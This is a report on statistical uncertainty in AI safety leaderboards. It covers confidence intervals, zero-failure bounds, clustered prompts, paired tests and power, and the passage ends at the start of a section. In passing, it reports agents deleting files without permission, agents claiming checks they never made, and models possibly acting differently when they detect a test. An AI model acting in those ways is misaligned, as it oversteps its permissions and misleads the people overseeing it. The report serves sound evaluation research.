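# Statistical uncertainty and spurious rankings in public AI safety leaderboards

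## How safety tests become a ranking

A safety leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on tests of safe behaviour. Some operators send every model the same list of harmful requests and count how often each one refuses. Others invite people to trick the models into misbehaving, or look at what a model did while working for a real user.

Every score in such a table is an estimate. The operators can try only a limited number of requests, a model may answer the same request differently the next time, and whoever marks the answers will get some wrong. Part of the published order is therefore due to chance, and a reader comparing adjacent models needs some way to tell how much.

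### From prompt to position

Nearly every leaderboard is produced in the same five steps. Its creators choose prompts (the texts that a model receives), collect the models' answers, grade them, average the grades into one score per model and sort the models by score.

Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' blind votes, launched a board in December 2026 on which all five are easy to see. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, Arena went through 180,000 real conversations between users and AI and picked out 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, including requests for help with cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It put each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in a sandbox with no internet connection. Other AI models then judged whether each run had actually helped with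 the request, which gave 3,675 graded runs per model. Averaging these gives a model's failure rate, the share of test cases in which it does the unsafe thing under test, so a lower rate is better.

At each step, another team could reasonably have chosen differently. For example, the grader, which is a person or (usually) an AI model, decides whether an answer was safe. A grader with a stricter standard for what counts as helping would raise the failure rates, perhaps not by the same amount for every model. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which has a public leaderboard of 24 models and 904 test scenarios, checked its AI grader against human judges because judging behaviour takes interpretation, and both humans and AI can be biased or inconsistent in it.

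Sorting the models by score discards the distances between them. In a ranking from 1 to 15, a gap of five percentage points looks the same as a gap of a tenth of a point.

### Fixed prompts, live attacks and agents at work

The most common design gives every model the same fixed list of harmful prompts. A current example is the Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026 with Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines five tests, one of which builds on *FORTRESS*, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), a set of 500 expert-written adversarial prompts. It also includes harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would otherwise come top. Arena's December board also uses a fixed list, made up of requests from real users that Arena reran offline.

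A live attack competition has no preset list of test cases. People compete to break the models, and each attempt is a test case. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes the results of one such contest, Hazard Hunt, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and ranked 24 models by the share of attempts that succeeded. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for the company's relaunched arena. The November contest drew 5.7 million attempts, but all 157,308 successful ones came from 1,179 people, about 130 each on average. Attempts by the same person using the same trick are hardly separate pieces of evidence, so the contest provides less evidence than the number of attempts suggests.

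Other boards observe agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, such as editing files or searching the web. The test cases are whatever jobs users bring. For its Alignment Index of October 2026, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and looked for failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have made checks that the agent never made. In such comparisons, one model could get easier jobs than another. On its separate board for agents' performance, Arena addresses this by assigning models to sessions at random, so over many sessions no model should get an easier mix.

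### How public boards arose

Such leaderboards are fairly new. In 2024, *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, reported that the main tests of ability were already fairly standard, but that each developer reported safety results on its own narrow choice of tests. The paper cited a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks (fixed tests that different teams can run) published since 2018, of which evaluations of the leading models had used 12. Outsiders often could not check the published results. For instance, the UK's AI Safety Institute had reported on five models without naming them.

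The group, based at Stanford, looked for public evaluations of 24 prominent models on five benchmarks, which covered violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Of the 120 pairs of model and benchmark, only 17 had a full public evaluation of the current model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had none. So the group ran all 24 models on all five benchmarks and published all the results.

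This made models comparable in a new way, but the scores were still inexact, and the five benchmarks varied widely in size. One had 58,492 questions about social bias, while SimpleSafetyTests had 100 prompts, so a single changed answer on it would move a model's failure rate by one percentage point.

The board has since grown. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, which covers one of the five benchmarks, lists answers from 81 models on the HELM board. It marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the best scores are bunched near the maximum. Chance can most easily reorder scores that are close together.

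### An invented board

Suppose a leaderboard tests ten models once on each of 200 harmful prompts. Model A fails on 6 prompts, or 3%, and Model B fails on 10, or 5%. The published table ranks A above B, but a difference of four prompts may not reflect a real difference in safety.

The 200 prompts are a *sample*, the cases that somebody tried. The *target population* is all the cases the leaderboard's readers care about, such as every request for help with fraud or violence that a user might plausibly send. Each model has a true failure rate over that population. Nobody can observe that rate, but A's 3% is an estimate of it.

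The *standard error* is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of sampling. If the operators repeatedly drew a fresh 200 prompts from the population and scored A on each set, A's score would vary around its true rate. The standard error, estimated from the one sample they have, is about 1.2 percentage points for A and about 1.5 for B, while the gap between their scores on the leaderboard is 2 points.

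A *confidence interval* turns this into a range, using a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Any one interval either contains the true rate or doesn't, and the leaderboard doesn't show which. The interval runs from roughly 1% to 6% for A and from roughly 3% to 9% for B. The overlap is a reason for caution about the order, but overlap alone doesn't show that the models are equally safe.

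A *p-value* is the probability that sampling alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one on the leaderboard if A and B had the same true failure rate. A p-value of 0.30 means that this would happen 30 times in 100, so gaps this large are common even between equally safe models. A small p-value means that such a gap would be rare. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the two models are equally safe, but the calculation already assumes that they are.

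*Statistical significance* means only that the p-value fell below a threshold the analyst set beforehand, by convention 0.05. It doesn't mean the result is important, as "significant" would suggest in ordinary English. A trivial gap becomes significant if the test uses enough prompts, and a gap that matters a great deal to users can easily miss the threshold in a test with 200.

### These prompts, or prompts like them

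People can mean two different things when they say that A did better than B, and the uncertainty depends on which they mean.

The narrow claim is that A fails less often than B on exactly these 200 prompts. For this claim, the prompts are the whole population. If the models always gave the same answers and the grader never erred, a result of 6 against 10 would prove the claim, with no standard error. Answers do vary and graders do err, so some uncertainty remains, but none of it comes from the choice of prompts. A developer who patches a model and reruns the same list to see whether the patch helped may need only this narrow claim.

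The wider claim is that A is less likely than B to comply with requests *of this kind*. Here the 200 prompts stand in for all the similar requests that nobody tested, so the result also depends on which prompts happened to be chosen.

Readers of a leaderboard nearly always want to know how safe a model is beyond the prompts tested, since hardly any user will ever type one of those 200 prompts word for word. Operators' practices also suggest that this broader safety is what matters. Gray Swan, for example, keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. A model trained on the test prompts can learn to refuse them and stay just as unsafe on others.

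Arena's December figures hint at how much the choice of prompts matters in practice. The model with the highest failure rate, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs, and 凤凰网 gives its rate as 68.3% when each request gets five tries. If every request had the same chance of working on every independent try, the five-try rate would be about 95%. Because the reported rate is far lower, some requests must work on this model much more often than others, so its score depends heavily on which requests Arena picked.

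The textbook standard error assumes that the prompts are a random sample from the target population, but almost nobody builds a safety test that way. When experts write 500 prompts, the population is something like "prompts that these experts might have written", which may not resemble what attackers will send next year. Arena's 735 requests are closer to a random sample because they started from real conversations, but they were then filtered for what a model ought to refuse.

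The population of test requests can differ even between evaluations that share a benchmark's name. The original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to its harmful requests, while the HELM leaderboard, as Stanford AIMS notes, gives each request to the model directly and uses a different grader. A low failure rate on the HELM version is therefore evidence of how a model handles plain requests, but little evidence of how it handles disguised ones.

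The standard error is still useful, but it is best read as the uncertainty that would remain if the prompts were a fair sample. It is therefore probably too small for anyone interested in a broader population. It also helps when operators say what they are estimating. Arena does this for its performance board, where it estimates the change in outcomes from using a given model instead of one picked at random, with extra weight on recent sessions, and reports a 95% interval for every estimate.

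### Whether the test measures safety

Whether the test measures safety at all is a separate question, which statisticians call validity. Operators can reduce sampling error by adding prompts, but more prompts do not fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

*RefusalBench* compared 19 models on biological research prompts in May 2026. Strict refusal rates on identical prompts ran from 0.1% to 94.6%, a gap too large to be chance. Yet the study argues that refusal rate puts the models in the wrong order. Part of the problem is that nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, which the researchers attributed to how they accessed the models rather than to the models themselves.

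It isn't clear that a single number can capture safety. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found separate underlying factors, including strictness in refusing and truthfulness. They also warn that benchmarks duplicate one another and that models may behave differently when they detect a test. *Pressure Reveals Character*, which used other tests and fewer models, reports a general alignment factor that accounts for much of the variation across 37 behaviours. The two findings can both be true because the tests differ, but anyone who combines several benchmarks into one rank is treating safety as a single property. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews such problems and offers a checklist for benchmark developers.

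The rest of this report covers sampling error, the narrower of the two problems. Even an excellent test can produce a ranking that is mostly noise.

### What the order of A and B depends on

A and B differ by four prompts. The narrow claim holds only if A would still be ahead on a second run of the same 200 prompts and the grader made too few mistakes to explain the gap. Four mistakes could be enough. If the grader passed two unsafe answers from A and failed two safe ones from B, the correct count is 8 failures each.

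The wider claim holds only if all of that is true and A also stays ahead on a different 200 prompts of the same kind. How the reader chose A and B also matters. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a reader who scans the table for an interesting gap has a good chance of finding one even if all ten models are equally safe.

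## How many prompts a failure rate needs

Model A failed on 6 of 200 prompts and Model B on 10. Before comparing them, it helps to know how precisely 200 prompts can estimate one model's failure rate. For now, we assume that the prompts are independent draws from the target population, that each model answers each prompt once, and that every answer is graded correctly.

### The square-root rule

Each prompt scores 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the average score is the true failure rate, p. A failure lies 1 − p away from that average and a safe answer lies p away. Squaring the two distances and weighting each by its probability gives the variance of one score, p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

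Variances of independent scores add, so the number of failures in n prompts has variance np(1 − p). The failure rate is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error (SE) is the square root:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Nobody knows p, so analysts put in the observed rate. For B this gives √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or 1.54 percentage points.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. B's standard error would fall to 0.77 points with 800 prompts and to 0.39 with 3,200. An operator needs about 1,800 prompts to estimate a rate of around 5% to within one point either way at 95% confidence, and about 7,300 to estimate it to within half a point. FORTRESS, one of the tests in the Safety Index, has 500 prompts, enough for about two points either way.

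The standard error gets smaller as a model gets safer, but it shrinks more slowly than the failure rate. When p is small, the standard error as a fraction of p is roughly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. The relative precision therefore depends on how many failures the test produces. With 6 failures, A's standard error is about 40% of its failure rate. Getting that down to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 10,000 prompts for a model that fails 1% of the time.

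### Where "plus or minus 1.96" fails

The usual 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for language-model tests. The interval runs from 0.6% to 5.4% for A and from 2.0% to 8.0% for B.

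The approximation breaks down near zero in two ways. A bell curve is symmetric, but a count of failures can't go below zero, so small counts have a lopsided distribution. With one, two or three failures in 200, the Wald interval extends into negative failure rates. The formula also uses the observed rate in place of the true one, so a model that happens to fail less often than its true rate gets a narrower interval. With no failures at all, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 200 prompts can't prove that the model never fails.

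A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 13% chance of getting through 200 prompts without a failure, and whenever that happens the Wald interval misses the true rate. In rare cases the interval also misses by lying entirely above the true rate. Overall, the nominal 95% interval captures the true rate only 86.5% of the time.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that textbook rules of thumb for when the Wald interval is safe to use are misleading. They called the interval's coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value, "chaotic".

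### Three better intervals

The *Wilson interval* asks which true rates are compatible with the observed one. For each candidate rate it uses that candidate's own standard error, and it keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Finding the two limits means solving a quadratic equation. With r for the observed rate and z for 1.96, they are:

( r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

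For A, this gives an interval of 1.4% to 6.4%, which correctly extends further above 3% than below it. Intervals calculated this way never go below zero or have zero width.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, often called exact, uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. Its upper limit for A is the true rate at which 6 or fewer failures would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower limit is the rate at which 6 or more failures would have that probability. This method guarantees at least 95% coverage, but the interval is usually wider than necessary.

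A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst believes about p before the test. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after k failures in n prompts the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. For A that is Beta(7, 195), and the interval is its middle 95%. Someone who accepts the prior can say the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that interval, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow.

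| Method | A: 6 of 200 | B: 10 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.6–5.4% | 2.0–8.0% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 1.4–6.4% | 2.7–9.0% | 0–1.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.1–6.4% | 2.4–9.0% | 0–1.8% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 1.4–6.4% | 2.8–9.0% | 0–1.8% |

For the model that truly fails 1% of the time, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain the true rate in 94.8% of tests with 200 prompts, and the Clopper–Pearson interval does in 98.4%. The choice of interval hardly matters when the failure rate is well above zero. With 100 failures in 500 prompts, the Wald interval is 16.5% to 23.5% and the Wilson interval is 16.7% to 23.7%.

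### How the intervals do on small tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked these methods on simulated language-model tests, where the true success rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. Then they counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

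With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to estimate how much their average varies, also fell short of its target coverage. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to theirs even on the smaller tests, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model's score.

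The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over success rates from 0 to 1, most of which are far from either end. Safe models have failure rates near zero, where the Wald interval does worse, as the 86.5% above shows even though that test was twice as large. The simulation also favored the Bayesian method, because the true rates came from the same flat distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew them from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, though the problem shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew.

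Miller's case for the central limit theorem assumes many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large tests. That seems right, at least for a single failure rate, since the Wilson interval takes about one line of code.

Most tests come with no interval, which is a more basic problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Arawjo ran separate simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items and also warns against the bootstrap.

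### When no prompt fails

Suppose a third model completes all 200 prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, because any higher rate would make zero failures even less likely.

For n prompts the equation is (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. A model with no failures on 200 prompts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1.5%. The upper limits in the table are higher because those intervals leave 2.5% on each side, while the rule puts all 5% on the upper side.

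The rule is standard in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a side effect never appears in a drug's trials, analysts use 3/n as the upper limit on its risk. Regulators require them to do this.

Turned around, the rule tells an operator how many clean trials a claim needs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact numbers at 95% confidence:

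| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

These numbers are minimums because they assume that nothing fails. A single failure raises the 2,995 prompts needed to about 4,740. Even a model that truly fails 1 time in 2,000, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 prompts without a failure. An operator who expects to support the claim should therefore plan for a much larger test.

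Most public benchmarks are far smaller than that. Kaur calculates that a clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would have a clean run 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 items, which gives a limit of about 1 in 701. Kaur concludes that such benchmarks are adequate for fairly common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A model that fails 1 time in 10,000 would comply with about 100 out of a million requests of the relevant kind.

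Developers can also gather evidence by having a team of attackers try to break the model. If the team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, Kaur calculates that one failed campaign provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts for telling a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. The 90% and 10% rates are illustrative. To use this argument, a developer would have to measure how often the attackers break models already known to be unsafe, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports this.

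### Prompts that come in families

The discussion so far has treated the prompts as independent, but test writers often fill in one template many ways, for example by asking for the same phishing email aimed at ten kinds of victim. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten such prompts, which statisticians call a cluster, carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

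Miller adapts a correction from the social sciences, the *clustered standard error*. Write s for the score on a prompt and s̄ for the overall failure rate:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different prompts i and j from the same cluster. A pair from one template adds a positive term if both answers are failures or both are safe, and a negative term if they differ. If scores within templates are unrelated, the terms roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error.

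A shortcut for doing this by hand is to subtract each template's expected number of failures at the overall rate from its observed number, square these differences, add them up, take the square root and divide by n.

Suppose that B's 200 prompts came from 20 templates with 10 prompts each, and that one template produced six of B's ten failures and another produced four. At a 5% failure rate, the expected number is half a failure per template. Those two templates differ from it by 5.5 and 3.5, and the other 18 by −0.5 each. The squares of these differences add up to 47. Dividing the square root of 47 by 200 gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, more than double the 1.5 points from the simple formula. The test is about as precise as one with 40 independent prompts. If a single template had produced all ten failures, the standard error would be 4.9 points, the same as the simple formula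 gives for one failure in 20 prompts.

The effect of clustering varies widely between tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the simple one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions would. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was 1.10.

The usual shortcut for planning is to divide the number of prompts, n, by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template. The result is roughly the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. With ten prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, 200 prompts give about the same precision as 105 independent ones.

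*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on real results. On a mathematics test built from templates, ρ was about 0.74. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The simple 95% interval stayed nearly the same width, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%. With a ρ that high, going from five problems per template to ten reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%, so writing new templates is a better use of effort. Coding tasks grouped by software project had a ρ of only about 0.04. Neither test measures safety, so leaderboard operators would have to estimate ρ for a set of jailbreak templates from their own results.

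The correction needs a reasonable number of clusters, since it estimates how much templates differ by comparing the ones in the test. When Qiu resampled whole templates, a method closely related to the clustered standard error, the intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates. For coding tasks from only two projects, the figure was 53%. Estimating ρ from other results on the same benchmark and widening the simple interval to match raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on the clustered standard error also had too little coverage on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every size.

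Besides templates, results can cluster by attacker, as in Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt, or by prompt, when a test repeats each one. In one test of its older model Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and 4 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Counting all 1,640 responses as independent would have been wrong, and the published figures don't give the number of harmful responses.

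### If the benchmark is the whole population

Some people object that none of this applies to a fixed benchmark, because an operator who runs all 200 prompts hasn't sampled anything and so has no sampling error to report.

Survey statistics has an exact version of this argument. When a sample includes n of a population's N members, the standard error is multiplied by about √(1 − n/N). Drawing 200 prompts from a list of 400 reduces it by about 30%, and running the whole list reduces it to zero. The objection is therefore correct for claims about that list alone.

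*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls the target of the narrow claim *benchmark accuracy* and that of the wider claim *generalized accuracy*. It analyses results from 22 models on three benchmarks. On a set of hard science questions, the simple standard error gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, according to NIST's announcement, *New Report*. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

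Test writers rarely draw their prompts at random from any wider population, which is a fair objection to reporting an interval that assumes they do. The interval could be too wide or too narrow. Prompts deliberately chosen to cover many kinds of request may give a better estimate of the failure rate than a random sample would, and prompts that reuse the writer's favourite tricks will give a worse one. But leaving out the interval doesn't solve the problem, because readers will generalise from the score anyway, and they may take a bare "3%" as exact.

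The objection does show that a narrow interval can guarantee little. Kaur points out that a model with no failures on test prompts could still fail at any rate in deployment, unless something links the two sets of requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries were ordinary chats, however, and a benchmark of attacks should look different from them. Comparing the benchmarks with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

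## Testing whether one model is safer than another

The data can't distinguish Model A from Model B on safety. Many readers would conclude this because the models' Wilson intervals overlap for most of their length, but overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ.

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If the scores come from separate sets of prompts and have the same standard error, s, each interval extends 1.96s to either side, so the intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92s apart. But the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s, so the difference becomes significant at 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.77s. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but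 the p-value for the difference is 0.03. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the p-value is below 0.05.

One possible fix is to draw narrower intervals. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found in simulations that checking whether 84% intervals overlap comes closest to matching a test at the 0.05 threshold. This works for separate samples, but most leaderboards give every model the same prompts, and in that case no fixed width is right.

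If one model fails 15 of 500 prompts and another fails 25, the intervals for their failure rates are 1.8% to 4.9% and 3.4% to 7.3%. These intervals are the same whether or not the models fail on the same prompts, but the p-value for the difference changes. If the second model fails on all 15 of the first model's prompts and ten more, the p-value is 0.002. If they have no failures in common, it is about 0.15. Readers therefore need an interval for the difference between the two failure rates, which has to be calculated from the results for each prompt.

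### The variance of a paired difference

A paired comparison uses the difference between the two models on each prompt. Here are the results for A and B:

| | B fails | B is safe |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 4 | 2 |
| A is safe | 6 | 188 |

Let a be 1 if A fails on a prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and define b the same way for B. The difference, b − a, averages 4/200, or 2 percentage points. Its variance is:

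Var(b − a) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

The covariance is the probability that both models fail on a prompt, minus the product of their separate failure rates. If the failures were unrelated, A and B would both fail on an average of about 0.3 prompts out of 200. They both fail on 4, so the covariance is 0.02 − 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.0185. The two variances add up to 0.0766, and subtracting twice the covariance leaves 0.0396, about half that sum.

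Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.41 points for the difference, compared with 1.96 if the pairing is ignored. The 95% interval for B's failure rate minus A's is therefore −0.8 to 4.8 points with pairing and −1.8 to 5.8 without it, and both intervals include zero.

Miller writes the same relationship in terms of the correlation r between the two models' scores:

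SE(difference)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B)

When the two standard errors are equal, pairing removes a share r of the variance. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it takes no extra prompts, and expects scores to be positively correlated even across unrelated models. In Miller's worked example the correlation is 0.5, so the reduction is a half, not a third as Miller states. The covariance is 1/24, and subtracting twice that from the unpaired variance of 1/6 leaves 1/12. The correlation for A and B is also about 0.5.

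The gain can be larger when the models are closely related. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare language models with compressed copies of themselves. When accuracy is around 50% and the two models disagree on about 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. In one case, a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points of accuracy. A test that treated the scores as independent did not detect the loss, while the paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002.

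If two models tend to fail on different prompts, the covariance between their scores is negative and the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one. The paired standard error is still the right one to use. Miller gives a clustered version for groups of related prompts.

### McNemar's test

The 4 prompts on which both models failed and the 188 on which both were safe can't show which model is safer. A test introduced by the psychologist Quinn McNemar in 1947 therefore uses only the remaining prompts, the 8 on which A and B differ. If the two true failure rates are equal, each of these 8 is as likely to be a failure by A as by B.

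B failed on 6 of the 8. With even odds on each, the chance that B fails on 6 or more is (28 + 8 + 1)/256, or 14.5%. Doubling this to include the chance that A fails on 6 or more gives an exact p-value of 0.29, so the test doesn't support ranking A above B.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which doesn't double the probability, because they only want to know whether compression made a model worse. That is reasonable when the analyst chooses the direction before seeing the data. Leaderboard readers usually learn which model is ahead from the same data used in the test, so the two-sided test is the right one.

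The exact test is stricter than it needs to be because so few splits are possible. With 8 disagreements, the result is significant at the 0.05 level only if all 8 go the same way, and with 5 or fewer it can never be significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) examined 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and found that the exact test's false positive rate never exceeded 3.7%. The paper recommends the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios, though nothing guarantees this. For A and B, the mid-p value is 0.29 − 0.11 = 0.18, so the conclusion stays the same.

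Some AI benchmarks already use McNemar's test. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a 268-question benchmark for research agents, reports it for every pair of models. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 20.1%. Its lead over GPT-5.2 (10.6%) was statistically significant, but its leads over Gemini Flash (18.4%, p = 0.24) and Llama 4 Maverick (17.9%, p = 0.16) were not.

Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out prompts on which two models are unlikely to differ, because only disagreements count and these prompts add cost without making the comparison more sensitive. In safety tests, they would include the many requests that every current model refuses. But dropping them would change what the failure rate means, so an operator who publishes failure rates as well as a ranking needs to keep them or report the two results separately.

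### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test needs scores of 0 or 1. Many leaderboards use graded scores or average several tests, and for these the usual tool is the *paired bootstrap*:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep both models' results for every prompt drawn, and calculate the difference between the two scores.
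3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing both models' results for each prompt together preserves the correlation between them. For A and B, the interval for the difference is −0.5 to 5.0 points. If the prompts come from templates, the analyst draws whole templates instead of individual prompts. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) used a paired bootstrap to compare two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. The gap was 0.58 points, with an interval from 2.24 points in favor of one version to 1.34 points in favor of the other.

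Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. It can also be wrong when failure rates are near zero. Suppose A had failed on 6 prompts and B on the same 6 plus 4 more. No resample could favour B, and only 1.8% of resamples would miss all 4 extra failures, so the 95% interval for the difference would start at 0.5 points and exclude zero. But the exact McNemar p-value for 4 disagreements out of 4 is 0.125, which is not significant at the 5% level. McNemar's test is the better choice when the models disagree on only a few prompts.

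### How many prompts a comparison needs

A *p*-value of 0.29 could mean that A and B are about equally safe, or that 200 prompts were too few to show a real difference. *Power* is the probability that a test finds a significant difference when a real difference of a stated size exists. By convention, analysts aim for 80%.

A difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of samples, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true difference, δ, must therefore be 2.80 standard errors. If v is the variance of the difference on one prompt, the standard error is √(v/n), and solving for n gives:

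n = 2.80² × v / δ²

For failure rates of 3% and 5%, δ is 0.02. With separate prompts for each model, v is 0.0766 and the test needs about 1,500 prompts per model to distinguish the two rates. With shared prompts and the overlap in the example, v is 0.0396 and the test needs about 780 prompts, each given to both models. This number depends heavily on the overlap. It would be about 385 if B failed wherever A did, and about 1,560 if they never failed on the same prompt. The exact McNemar test is stricter, so it needs somewhat more prompts than the formula gives.

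If the true rates are 3% and 5%, with the same overlap, the exact test on 200 prompts has about 17% power, and the mid-p version about 25%. A non-significant result was therefore likely even if A is safer.

The same formula, solved for δ, gives the smallest difference a test can reliably detect. With 200 prompts and disagreement on 4% of them, that difference is about 4 points, so nearly every disagreement would have to go the same way. It is larger when failure rates are closer to 50%. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of safety in AI agents, states that it could detect differences of 10 to 13 points with about 252 cases per model and condition. That was enough for the effects it reported, which were 21 to 57 points, but a leaderboard of that size couldn't reliably rank models that are 2 or 3 points apart.

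Kaur calculated the power of eight safety test suites to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate. The power was 18.7% for HarmBench, 22.6% for AdvBench and 59.3% for the largest suite. A two-sided test with 80% power would need 4,670 prompts per model. These figures assume that each model gets different prompts, so a paired comparison on the same prompts would probably have more power. Still, the failure rates in Kaur's example are realistic for the safest models on a leaderboard.

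Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend estimating power by simulation when no formula fits the design. The analyst assumes a true difference between the two models and a rate at which they agree, generates thousands of simulated datasets, runs the planned test on each and counts how many results are significant. The assumed difference should come from outside the data. Card and colleagues warn that power calculated from the observed gap adds nothing to the p-value.

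### What weak tests get wrong

A test with low power misses most real differences. It also distorts the ones it finds.

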